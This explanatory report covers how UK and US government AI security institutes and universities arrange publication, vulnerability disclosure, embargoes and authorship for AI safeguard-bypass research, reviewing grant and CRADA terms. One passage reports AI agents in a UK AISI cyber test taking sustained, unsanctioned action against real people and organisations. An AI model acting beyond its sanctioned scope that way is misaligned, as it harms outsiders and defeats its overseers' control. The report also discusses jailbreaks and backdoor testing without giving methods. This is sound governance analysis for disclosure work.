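# Publication, vulnerability disclosure and joint authorship in AI security research by governments and universities

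## What must governments and universities agree on when they study AI security together?

AI security research examines how people can attack, manipulate or misuse AI systems, and how developers can defend those systems. Much of the work is looking for flaws. A researcher might find a way to make a chatbot explain something it should refuse to explain, or to make an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) hand over a user's password. A finding like this is a scientific result, but if it is described in enough detail, an attacker could follow it. Universities normally publish their results, while security officials normally try to keep attack instructions from circulating. Before they work together, they have to agree on who may publish and when, who hears of a flaw first, what stays out of the paper and whose names go on it.

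In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mainly handles the government's side of this work. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles it.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A doctoral student at a university and two researchers at a government institute discover a single technique that defeats the protections on models from three companies. The first company has lent the institute an unreleased model for testing. The second sells a chatbot to the public. The third offers an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the company cannot recall or repair every copy. The team hopes to submit its work to a conference whose deadline is in six weeks.

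### The two institutes

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of a taskforce it had announced that April. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the jobs of testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Under the same paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It cannot order a company to fix a flaw, and its early access to models depends on what the companies have agreed to give.

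Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, announced the change of name to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The government narrowed the institute's remit at the same time. The founding paper had included bias and discrimination among the things to test, but eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported the government as saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the department had used "AI security" to mean protecting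 AI systems against attack, but in the institute's new name "security" also covers the crimes and attacks that AI might help people commit.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and divided up the functions of its old department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Some of the institute's web pages still name the old department.

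CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its evaluations and agreements carry the earlier name, CAISI.

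The centre's mandate, as set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is more commercial and more national than the British one. The centre writes security guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversary countries' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and represents American interests abroad against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation. NIST names companies and federal agencies as the centre's partners in these tasks and does not mention universities, whereas the British founding paper promised partnerships with leading academics.

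### What each side gains and risks

Both institutes need outside researchers because they are small for their remit. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, and its published agenda ranges from cyber-attacks to human persuasion. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a somewhat smaller gap, with UK AISI having almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff.

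To evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI used private benchmarks, or unpublished sets of test tasks, that it had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Academics usually publish their work, but those who helped build these benchmarks have good reason not to publish them, because a test set loses much of its value once developers can train their models on it.

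The main attraction for a university is access. The British government conceded in its founding paper that advanced AI is "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society". The AI Security Institute lists among its resources £66 million a year, priority use of public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, early access to leading models and over £15 million for grants. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or absent safeguards. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. A professor working alone would usually have only the public product. An institute's partners do not automatically share its access, so in the invented case the student may be able to study the first company's unreleased model only through her two co-authors. Universities can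 also receive money directly. NIST, for example, awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a research centre on AI testing.

Academics who want a flaw fixed also have reason to work with an institute that AI companies already listen to. UK AISI tells developers where their safeguards are weak and passes its findings to policymakers in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models, and none credited to CAISI.

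Researchers who work with a government may have to accept that some of their work stays secret. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* warns that the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and it omits details of the institute's work on dual-use science, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The institute announced that limit, but others are harder to predict. In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days looking for flaws in several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST did not publish the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with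 the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so the account of the motive relies on anonymous sources.

Delay can come from outside the project. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, and in the autumn the centre issued guidance on AI incidents with two federal security agencies (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Still, a university partner with a paper waiting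 in June could have done little about an executive order.

Independence is harder to measure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry; others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. In Britain, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a sign of a turn towards military and security uses of AI. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a scientific finding, but both give a university reason to ask, before it signs an agreement, who its partner answers to and what they may demand.

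### The basic terms

The technique in the invented case is a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, which is an input or method that makes an AI system produce what its developer's protections should block. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. The team would write to the three companies before saying anything in public. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo. If it lasts 60 days, the student cannot describe the bypass in a public talk on day 40.

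A joint paper lists staff of a government institute and staff of a university as authors. The team's paper would be joint if the student and either of her colleagues signed it. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online, usually on the arXiv server, before or without peer review. The student could post one the evening she finished writing.

In peer review, independent experts assess a paper for a journal or conference. For example, *Science*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the UK AI Security Institute's study of how AI models persuade people. In pre-publication review, a funder, employer, government or company reads a manuscript before its release. The institute's security staff might ask researchers to remove the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards. Peer reviewers mainly check whether a paper is correct, but an official or company lawyer may object to its release even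 if they accept everything in it.

### Three sets of duties

Academic careers reward early and full publication. Credit goes largely to whoever publishes first, doctoral students need papers to get jobs, and other scientists cannot check a result without the method. Security officials are held responsible if criminals use a published bypass before AI companies have repaired their models, however well the paper is received. The companies want to protect their products and reputation. Only they can repair their own services, which gives them a fair claim to early notice, but it also gives them a chance to press for softer wording or a later publication date.

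The interests of governments, universities and developers partly overlap. Many of UK AISI's researchers came from universities and want to publish, and most academics would not knowingly help a criminal just to meet a deadline. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one large developer sees some value in government testing. Governments are also divided internally. Analysts in the Hindustan Times story expected CAISI to share less with other researchers if the security agencies gained more control over it.

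Silence does not always limit harm either. Users cannot guard against a flaw they don't know about, and a company under no public pressure may delay the fix. Withholding the method helps only until someone else finds it. Whether silence limits harm therefore depends largely on facts the team will not have in the first week, such as how easily another group could discover the same bypass and how quickly each company can block it. For the open-weight model, the usual agreement to stay silent until the flaw is fixed has no obvious end, because old copies remain in use whatever the company does.

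Timing makes all this worse, because the conference deadline is six weeks (42 days) after the discovery. If the institute wants 30 days to review the manuscript, the team must finish it within 12 days of the discovery, perhaps before any company has confirmed the flaw. If the companies ask for 90 days to make repairs, the conference deadline falls 48 days before the embargo ends. Submitting a paper doesn't necessarily make it public, since many conferences keep submissions confidential during review. But some post them openly, and even a confidential submission shows the method to strangers.

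The team has to decide at least the following, though some of the answers may already be in a grant or contract that the student has never read.

- Whom do they tell first? They could write to all three companies on the same day, or begin with the one whose product exposes the most people. The institute's staff may also want to inform other parts of their government, or an allied one, before any company has a fix. (The British founding paper spoke of supporting a clear process for academics to report vulnerabilities.)
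- How long does the embargo last, and does one date bind everybody? The second company might repair its chatbot in a week while the first asks for three months.
- Do they submit in six weeks or wait for the next conference? A peer reviewer may work for one of the three companies, or for a competitor.
- May the student post a preprint, and does she need anyone's consent?
- What do they leave out? The working inputs, the code, the success rates and the companies' names are all candidates, and most of these omissions would make the result harder to check as well as harder to misuse.
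- Can they use the results from the unreleased model, which its developer lent to the institute and not to the university?
- Who reviews the manuscript before release, and with what power? A right to comment within 30 days differs greatly from a right to forbid publication.
- Whose names go on the paper? If the institute withdraws its two researchers from the list of authors, the university must know whether it may publish alone, and who would then answer for the experiments that those two ran.
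- What happens if another group publishes the same bypass in week four, while the companies are still working on their repairs?

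## How are the partnerships organised?

How the university came to work with the government determines the answers to some of the team's questions before anyone finds a flaw. The student's supervisor may have written to the institute with an idea, won one of its grants, or joined a laboratory in which an intelligence agency is a partner. An American university may have signed a research agreement that brings it no money. In some other countries, the government's institute is based in a university or does part of its work through an academic body.

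These partnerships differ a good deal in who pays, who employs the researchers and who chooses the research question. Companies nearly always grant the initial access to their unreleased models, so control over that access varies less.

### Joint projects

UK AISI's academic engagement programme is the least formal route. In *Academic Engagement*, which still carries its old name, the AI Safety Institute, it invites academics to send an expression of interest with a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal. The academic and the institute's researchers then revise the idea together until they reach a topic that interests both. A project usually lasts four to six months.

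The institute gives three early examples. It looked for ways to reduce deception in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, with Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley. It worked with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from a trained model. It also worked with Oxford on a survey of unlearning methods.

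Academics propose the research question, but the institute asked for work in areas where it already had teams: safeguards, the science of evaluations, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It based its priorities partly on workshops with outside researchers at the hacking conference DEF CON 32, so some academics could influence them before anybody applied.

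The institute decides case by case whether to offer money or computing. The university presumably keeps paying its own staff and students, and the institute pays its own staff. This suits a professor with an established laboratory better than a junior researcher who needs a salary. The institute also offers partners the chance to work with its experts and expects them to make the results public, but does not promise access to unreleased models.

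The work in the invented case could easily have begun this way. The short timetable would then be a problem, because a team that found its bypass in the last month of a four-month project would still be under a 90-day embargo after the project ended. The call has no closing date, but the page is old, so applicants should check that the institute is still accepting proposals.

### Grants

A grant gives a university money to hire people and run its own project. The researchers remain employees of their universities or other host organisations. UK AISI has run three grant programmes, all of which have passed their closing dates.

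The AI Safety Institute's first grants, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024. They offered up to £200,000 a project for research on how society could withstand the risks of AI, for example in health care or critical infrastructure, rather than on making the models themselves safer. According to the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, would run the peer review of applications. Reviewers from outside the institute and its partner funders would carry out a first sift, and the organisers kept the option of shortlisting partly at random. An expert panel would then assess the shortlist. The institute made the final choice, based on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. The reviewers judged only proposals, so their role ended long before there were papers to publish.

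The project leader had to work for an organisation in Britain, which could pass up to 30% of the grant to foreign partners. The institute also required grant holders to present work in progress at regular meetings, so it can hear of a result well before publication. It selected 20 projects, which would cost £4 million in total at the maximum award. They are still under way, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. That page does not list the second phase of larger grants that the institute had planned.

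The Challenge Fund deals more directly with attacks and safeguards. It opened in March 2025, and the UK government described it as a £5 million programme. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support between 25 and 100 projects. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply, provided they passed the institute's checks. Applicants sent an expression of interest, and shortlisted applicants worked with a "research sponsor" from the institute to revise their full proposals.

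The sponsor's help makes it harder to say who chose the research question. Formally the applicant did, but the sponsor worked for the organisation that was about to decide on the funding, and few applicants would ignore the sponsor's suggestions. The joint projects involve similar bargaining, though the academic usually has less money at stake.

The institute published two different timetables for the fund. On its own grants page, it expected to take two to four weeks over the first stage and up to four weeks over the final decision, and to pay monthly in arrears as researchers reported on their milestones. In the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, on the government's grants website, it allowed 12 weeks for each stage and planned to pay at the end of the project, once it had approved a final evaluation report. Under this second timetable, the university must pay salaries for the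 whole project before it receives any money from the fund. Both timetables allowed for exceptions, so a university would have to check its own grant agreement. In a July 2025 notice, the AI Security Institute (2025) gave 1 August as the closing date. Its grants page does not give the number of projects the fund has supported.

The Alignment Project is by far the largest programme and funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000.

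The AI Security Institute planned to spend one week on the first sift. It then gave the 101 shortlisted applicants four weeks with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Successful applicants could also receive cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from the institute's alignment team.

Some of the money comes from companies whose models the researchers may study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders. The institute's description of the selection process mentions no role for these companies, but a grant holder could still report a flaw to a firm that helps pay for the research. The risk looks small for the projects that the institute chose to describe. For instance, economists at Yale and MIT are modelling the incentives around AI systems and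 a Stanford team is trying to make model training more predictable, and neither project is likely to produce a working jailbreak.

In February the AI Security Institute promised another round for the summer, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. A government package announced in October 2026 includes an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

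### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain also has a standing partnership between universities and its security agencies, under a different part of government. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR, 2024) began in November 2024 with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which several departments share. Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty (2024) told Parliament in *Laboratory for AI Security Research* that the Foreign Office leads the programme and that its work is meant to inform the strategies and operations of all relevant departments.

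Its partners include GCHQ, which is Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ and advises the public and businesses on cyber-attacks. The academic partners have separate jobs:

- Five departments at Oxford support a first group of ten doctoral students. A university centre on cyber security also studies AI supply chains, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*.
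- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, studies vulnerabilities in AI models and ways to detect interference with them.
- Queen's University Belfast runs a workspace where companies and academics can develop and demonstrate security technology.

Plexal, an innovation company in London, handles relations with industry. It defines AI security as the defence of AI systems against hostile action, which is narrower than UK AISI's current remit.

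The laboratory seems to have room for both open and secret research. Doughty expected most of its work to be classified. However, Horton (2024) reported in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* that the partners and the government had committed themselves to "research outputs where appropriate". Doctoral students normally need a thesis that other researchers can read, so the Oxford group presumably works mainly on open research. Neither the minister in his answer nor the university in its announcement explained which work would be open and which secret. A student would want to know that before starting, since she might otherwise spend three years on results she cannot show to an employer.

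Doughty said that the government would work closely with industry and academia to set the research priorities. Other universities can become involved through the Alan Turing Institute, which plans to work with academics in Britain and close allied countries. The institute had already commissioned projects from other researchers through its *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024), part of a programme with government agencies. The projects had to run between September 2024 and the end of March 2025 and were meant to produce usable tools as well as new ideas. The theme was based on the agencies' needs, and academics competed to propose ways of meeting them.

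Oxford described the government's money as a first investment that should attract much more from industry. Some industry funding has followed. LASR ran a 2025 programme on AI agent security with support from the technology company Cisco, and Plexal's *Laboratory for AI Security Research* describes a further collaboration between Cisco, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre in the north-west of England. In March 2026 LASR was offering no doctoral places. Its calls on AI agents and on AI infrastructure closed that month, and one on supply chains closed in July. The partners' public descriptions cover people, themes and workspace, but not whether the researchers can use unreleased models.

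### American research agreements and the NIST AI Consortium

In the United States, government laboratories often work with outsiders under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA, but not to pay its non-federal partner. A university that signs one therefore funds its own researchers. NIST can pay universities by other means, as it did with Carnegie Mellon.

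CAISI signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data that its owners want to keep private. They aim to find ways of testing AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). OpenMined provides its software, and the two organisations do the research together. The agreement does not involve a university, but the method could matter a great deal to universities. A company might be more willing to let academics test an unreleased model if the academics never held a copy, and they could keep their test set from the company.

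NIST uses the same kind of contract with many partners at once in its AI Consortium. It announced the group in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and gathered more than 280 organisations, including large AI developers and universities. On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and changed its scope. The consortium had worked on guidelines and standards for measuring AI. It still works on measurement, but NIST now also wants it to encourage innovation and promote the use of American AI.

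NIST has set up six task groups, so a university largely chooses from NIST's questions instead of bringing its own. Two of the groups deal directly with security. One will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on problems in language models, including leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack. The other, which NIST is restarting, covers chemical and biological security. The remaining four groups will draft testing standards, build tools for labelling risks, look for gaps in evaluation methods and write templates for documenting AI systems.

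An organisation applies with a letter describing the expertise, products, data or models it can contribute. A company could therefore make a model available through the consortium, although membership alone does not oblige it to. NIST screens the applicants and selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It accepts letters at any time and will probably review them twice a year. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. NIST gives an organisation the contract template only after it qualifies, so a university's lawyers may not see the terms until late in the process.

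Existing members did not have to apply again, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, states that each organisation's agreement must name every individual who takes part, including people who help informally or briefly and those who never speak to NIST or another member. Someone new to a team cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. The amendment also limits what members may say in public about the consortium.

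The naming rule is a small nuisance for a company with a stable team, but a bigger problem for university laboratories, whose members change every term. If the invented student's project belonged to the consortium, she could not ask a new colleague to help repeat an experiment at short notice. The rule would, however, give a list of the people involved to anyone investigating a leak or deciding who must observe an embargo. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

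### Institutes inside or alongside academic bodies

In 2024, Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI Safety Institute. Canada founded its own institute the same year and runs part of the institute's research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that brings together academics from many universities. The Canadian institute and CIFAR are both listed among the funders of Britain's Alignment Project, so a researcher in a third country may receive Canadian support through a British competition.

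Under the Singaporean model, the people who run the government's tests work in a university. They don't have to negotiate with a separate academic employer before they publish, and the institute can use the university's students and laboratories. But the government still supports the institute and relies on its findings, and a company that objects to a paper could complain to either the university or the ministry. The university and the government are further apart under the Canadian model, because a professor who works with CIFAR is still employed by a university.

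In February 2024 the British institute also announced a collaboration with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science. Inria's scientists routinely publish their work, which makes Inria a more natural partner for joint papers than a ministry would be.

Britain is also creating a body outside government, the AI Biosecurity Lab. It will be an independent non-profit that works with public bodies and academic institutions, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are each offering up to £100 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind will provide access to its own models and work with the lab on research. If OpenAI and Anthropic supply all of the credits, the face value will be twice the government's contribution, although credits cost a company less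 than cash. The government has said little so far about how the lab will operate. Its academic partners will want to know whether they can use the credits themselves, and what happens if they find that one of the donated models gives dangerous help with biology.

### Where access to models comes from

UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announces continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, a partnership with ElevenLabs on voice systems in February 2026, and one with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May. CAISI has its own testing agreements with companies.

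Good relations with a developer can give an institute access that hardly anyone else has. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. UK AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

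Governments can share some of this access with each other. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models and exchange expert staff, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Academics whose grants include model credits can study the models a company sells, which is enough to find many jailbreaks, but credits do not normally give access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

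The institute has reason to be careful about giving more outside researchers access. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations. Those changes concern the institute's own tests, but they may well slow its decisions to let university partners experiment on the same systems.

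### The five forms compared

| Form | Who pays | Who employs the researchers | Who chooses the question | Who controls access to models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint projects with UK AISI | Mostly each side for its own people; UK AISI may add money or computing | The university and the institute, separately | The academic proposes and both sides refine, within the institute's priorities | Companies, through their agreements with the institute | Rolling call on an old page; applicants should check |
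| UK AISI grants | UK AISI; in the Alignment Project also companies, charities and other public bodies | The university or other host | The applicant, often with an institute sponsor; UK AISI made the final choice for the systemic grants | Companies; some grant holders receive credits for commercial models | All three programmes closed; 20 systemic and at least 60 alignment projects funded |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | The Integrated Security Fund, with £8.22 million at the start; some support from industry | The partner universities, institutes and agencies | The government, with industry and academia | No public account | Active; no doctoral places open in March 2026 |
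| US CRADAs and the NIST AI Consortium | Each partner for its own work | Each partner | NIST sets the consortium's task groups; the parties agree the subject of a single CRADA | Companies, which may contribute models | New scope since May 2026; NIST expected work to resume in August |
| Institutes inside or alongside academic bodies | Mainly governments; companies add model credits for Britain's new biosecurity lab | A university in Singapore; mostly the academics' own universities in CIFAR's work | The institute or academic body, within a remit from government | Companies | Singapore and Canada since 2024; Britain's biosecurity lab is new |

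## What do the funding agreements say about publication?

Several of the contracts behind these partnerships are public, at least as templates or summaries. They include a sample grant agreement from the Alignment Project, the conditions of the earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants, the terms for a public supercomputer and two model agreements from NIST. None of them gives a government a general right to forbid a scholarly paper, but they give officials other ways to delay a paper or limit its contents. They have no specific rules for flaws that researchers find in somebody else's AI model.

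### Does the Alignment Project require approval of papers?

The most detailed British document is *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's former department, wrote this template for the projects it funded itself. The programme's other funders may use different terms, and signed agreements may differ from the template. It looks unfinished, because one official asks a colleague in a margin comment whether to change the list of defaults, and the bank form gives the currency as UAE dirhams.

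The template does not require researchers to seek approval for a paper. The closest requirement is in paragraph 12.1, which covers confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. The grant recipient, normally a university, needs the department's written consent before disclosing such information to anyone not directly involved in the project.

How far this restricts a paper depends on what counts as confidential and whose information it is. DSIT defines "Confidential Information" broadly, as information that one side discloses to the other, whether or not it is marked confidential. The definition includes plans, designs, software and "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". It excludes information that is already public, or that the recipient already had or developed independently. Even so, a result would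 probably become confidential information as soon as the team reported it to the institute.

Under paragraph 17.2, the recipient owns the rights in all the material it produces during the funding period, including reports, databases and know-how. The university therefore seems to own the results that its researchers produce by themselves, so it can publish most papers without consent. It would still need consent to disclose an unpublished test that the institute had shown to the team.

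Paragraph 17.2 covers material from the recipient and its representatives, such as employees and consultants, but does not settle who owns a finding that a university researcher and an institute researcher made together. The department could reasonably claim that part of such a finding belongs to the Authority. This situation could arise quite easily, because each grant's manager is a research lead at UK AISI and may well suggest an experiment. A doctoral student's position is also uncertain if she is not an employee, so the university should check its own rules on student work.

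DSIT's template also defines "Publication" as any announcement, comment or publicity material about the project or the department, but no working clause uses the term in this sense. The definition may be left over from another contract. A university should check for it in the agreement it signs, because an approval rule that used this definition could cover a press release or a blog post, and perhaps a paper.

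### What can the department do with the results?

The university owns its results, but the department receives a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use them in support of other projects. "Use" includes copying, publishing and selling the material, and allowing others to do the same. The department does not have to wait for the researchers' paper or for a company to repair its model, so it could publish a method before the student who discovered it does, if that supported another project. The licence could also help to get a flaw fixed, for instance if the institute passed the team's test code to another group working on defences.

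The department will learn of most findings early because recipients report every month. It may use those reports when it publicises the grant. It may also share a recipient's confidential information with other government departments and contractors if this is necessary and they promise to keep it confidential. The department decides whether to release information under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official records. It must take reasonable steps to tell the recipient about a request, but it need not consult the recipient before releasing anything. A careful team would therefore describe an unrepaired flaw only in general terms in its monthly report and leave out the inputs that exploit it.

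In return, the department's grant can cover the cost of publishing and publicising results if the grant manager considers it a research grant. It covers only payments made during the funding period, so the university might have to pay a journal's fee itself if an embargo delayed the paper beyond the end of that period.

Researchers must acknowledge the department's support in anything that refers to the funded work, including talks, and use its name and logo "where appropriate" or on request. Some conferences hide authors' identities from peer reviewers, and an acknowledgement could reveal them. The words "where appropriate" probably allow the team to leave the acknowledgement out of the submission and add it to the final version.

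### Money, reputation and termination

The department has more influence over a paper through its control of the money than through its confidentiality rules. Either side may end the agreement at any time, without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice. The standard terms required three months' notice, but DSIT's covering letter shortened this. Without public holidays, 30 working days is six weeks, the same time the invented team has before its conference deadline. When the grant ends, the university must return unspent money unless the department lets the university keep it, and the department does not cover the cost of dismissing staff.

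Other provisions concern reputation. The recipient must immediately report any event that interferes with the project, including events that could damage the reputation of DSIT or the project. The recipient is in default if a director or employee "brings the Authority into disrepute". The department may then suspend payments, end the grant or demand back everything it has paid. For an average Alignment Project award, the repayment could be about £450,000.

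DSIT does not define disrepute or make an exception for honest research, so it is unclear whether a critical paper would count. Suppose the team showed that one of the institute's own tests had missed an obvious jailbreak. Most academics would call that a normal scientific result, and demanding the money back would probably do the department more harm than the paper had. The department must normally give a recipient time to correct a default, but only if it thinks the default can be corrected, and a university cannot easily take back a paper that people have already downloaded. A nervous university lawyer might ask for changes to the paper even if no official had objected to it.

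The template does not oblige recipients to publish. Its performance measures are blank, so the parties could make a paper one of the project's milestones. That would help the researchers argue against any attempt to suppress the paper. However, a long embargo could then put the recipient in default, which happens if the department decides that the recipient is not making satisfactory progress towards its milestones.

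### British terms that favour publication

Recipients of the Systemic AI Safety Grants own their results, but the AI Safety Institute and its partner funders require them to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence, which lets other people use and change it. Any exception needs written agreement from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of Britain's research councils, so a team that wants to keep its code private has to ask a research funder rather than the institute's security staff.

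This suits most research on how society can withstand AI risks, but it is awkward for attack software. A team might write a program that automatically searches for ways around a hospital chatbot's safeguards. Doctors and developers could use it to test their systems, but an attacker could use it to cause harm. The phrase "every reasonable effort" allows the team to wait for a repair before releasing the program, since the funders set no release date. It is less clear that the team could withhold the program permanently without written permission.

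The funders also require quarterly progress updates and allow extensions only in exceptional circumstances. A project that discovered a flaw near its end could not count on extra time to wait for a company to fix it. The funders may also suspend a grant if a team neglects "trusted research", UKRI's term for managing the risks of international collaboration.

Researchers can take on similar duties by using publicly funded computers, such as Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol built partly for AI safety research. Its funding terms, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, give users the rights in their results unless the parties agree otherwise. The university and the public funder must make every reasonable effort to ensure that their users commit to sharing useful results with the public and others who could benefit. Users must also not do the research for private or commercial gain.

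A company whose model has a flaw is clearly among those who could benefit from hearing about it. Reporting the flaw privately would be a good first step, but the public would still have a claim to the useful results later. A student who hopes to collect the company's reward for finding the flaw should ask about the ban on private gain before using the machine.

At least in principle, these terms also apply to the government's own researchers. The list of intended users includes the taskforce that became UK AISI, and the funder is responsible for the users it approves. The institute warns that it cannot publish all its methods, but this does not necessarily conflict with the terms, because the duty covers only useful results and requires only reasonable efforts. Still, a university partner could cite the terms if the institute wanted to keep a harmless result from Isambard-AI private indefinitely.

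### The American research agreements

The publication clause in NIST's template *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (CRADA, 2018) requires each side to give the other 30 days to review the text before submitting a paper or abstract, or otherwise publicly disclosing the project's data or inventions. The clause covers preprints and talks as well as journal articles. It also lets a university review NIST's manuscripts.

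The other party reviews the manuscript only for patentable information that nobody has yet protected and proprietary information included by accident. NIST defines proprietary information as confidential material that the outside partner developed at private expense and gave to NIST, so NIST has few secrets of its own to protect under this clause when it reviews a university's manuscript. It may comment on the risk of publishing an attack, but the clause does not allow it to forbid publication on that ground.

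Patents can cause a longer delay. Each side must promptly tell the other about any invention, and the side that receives this information may not pass it on until somebody files a patent application or both sides confirm in writing that they don't want one. A new method of attack might conceivably qualify as an invention, and a defence against it is more likely to. If neither side intends to patent the method, confirming this in writing early would avoid the delay.

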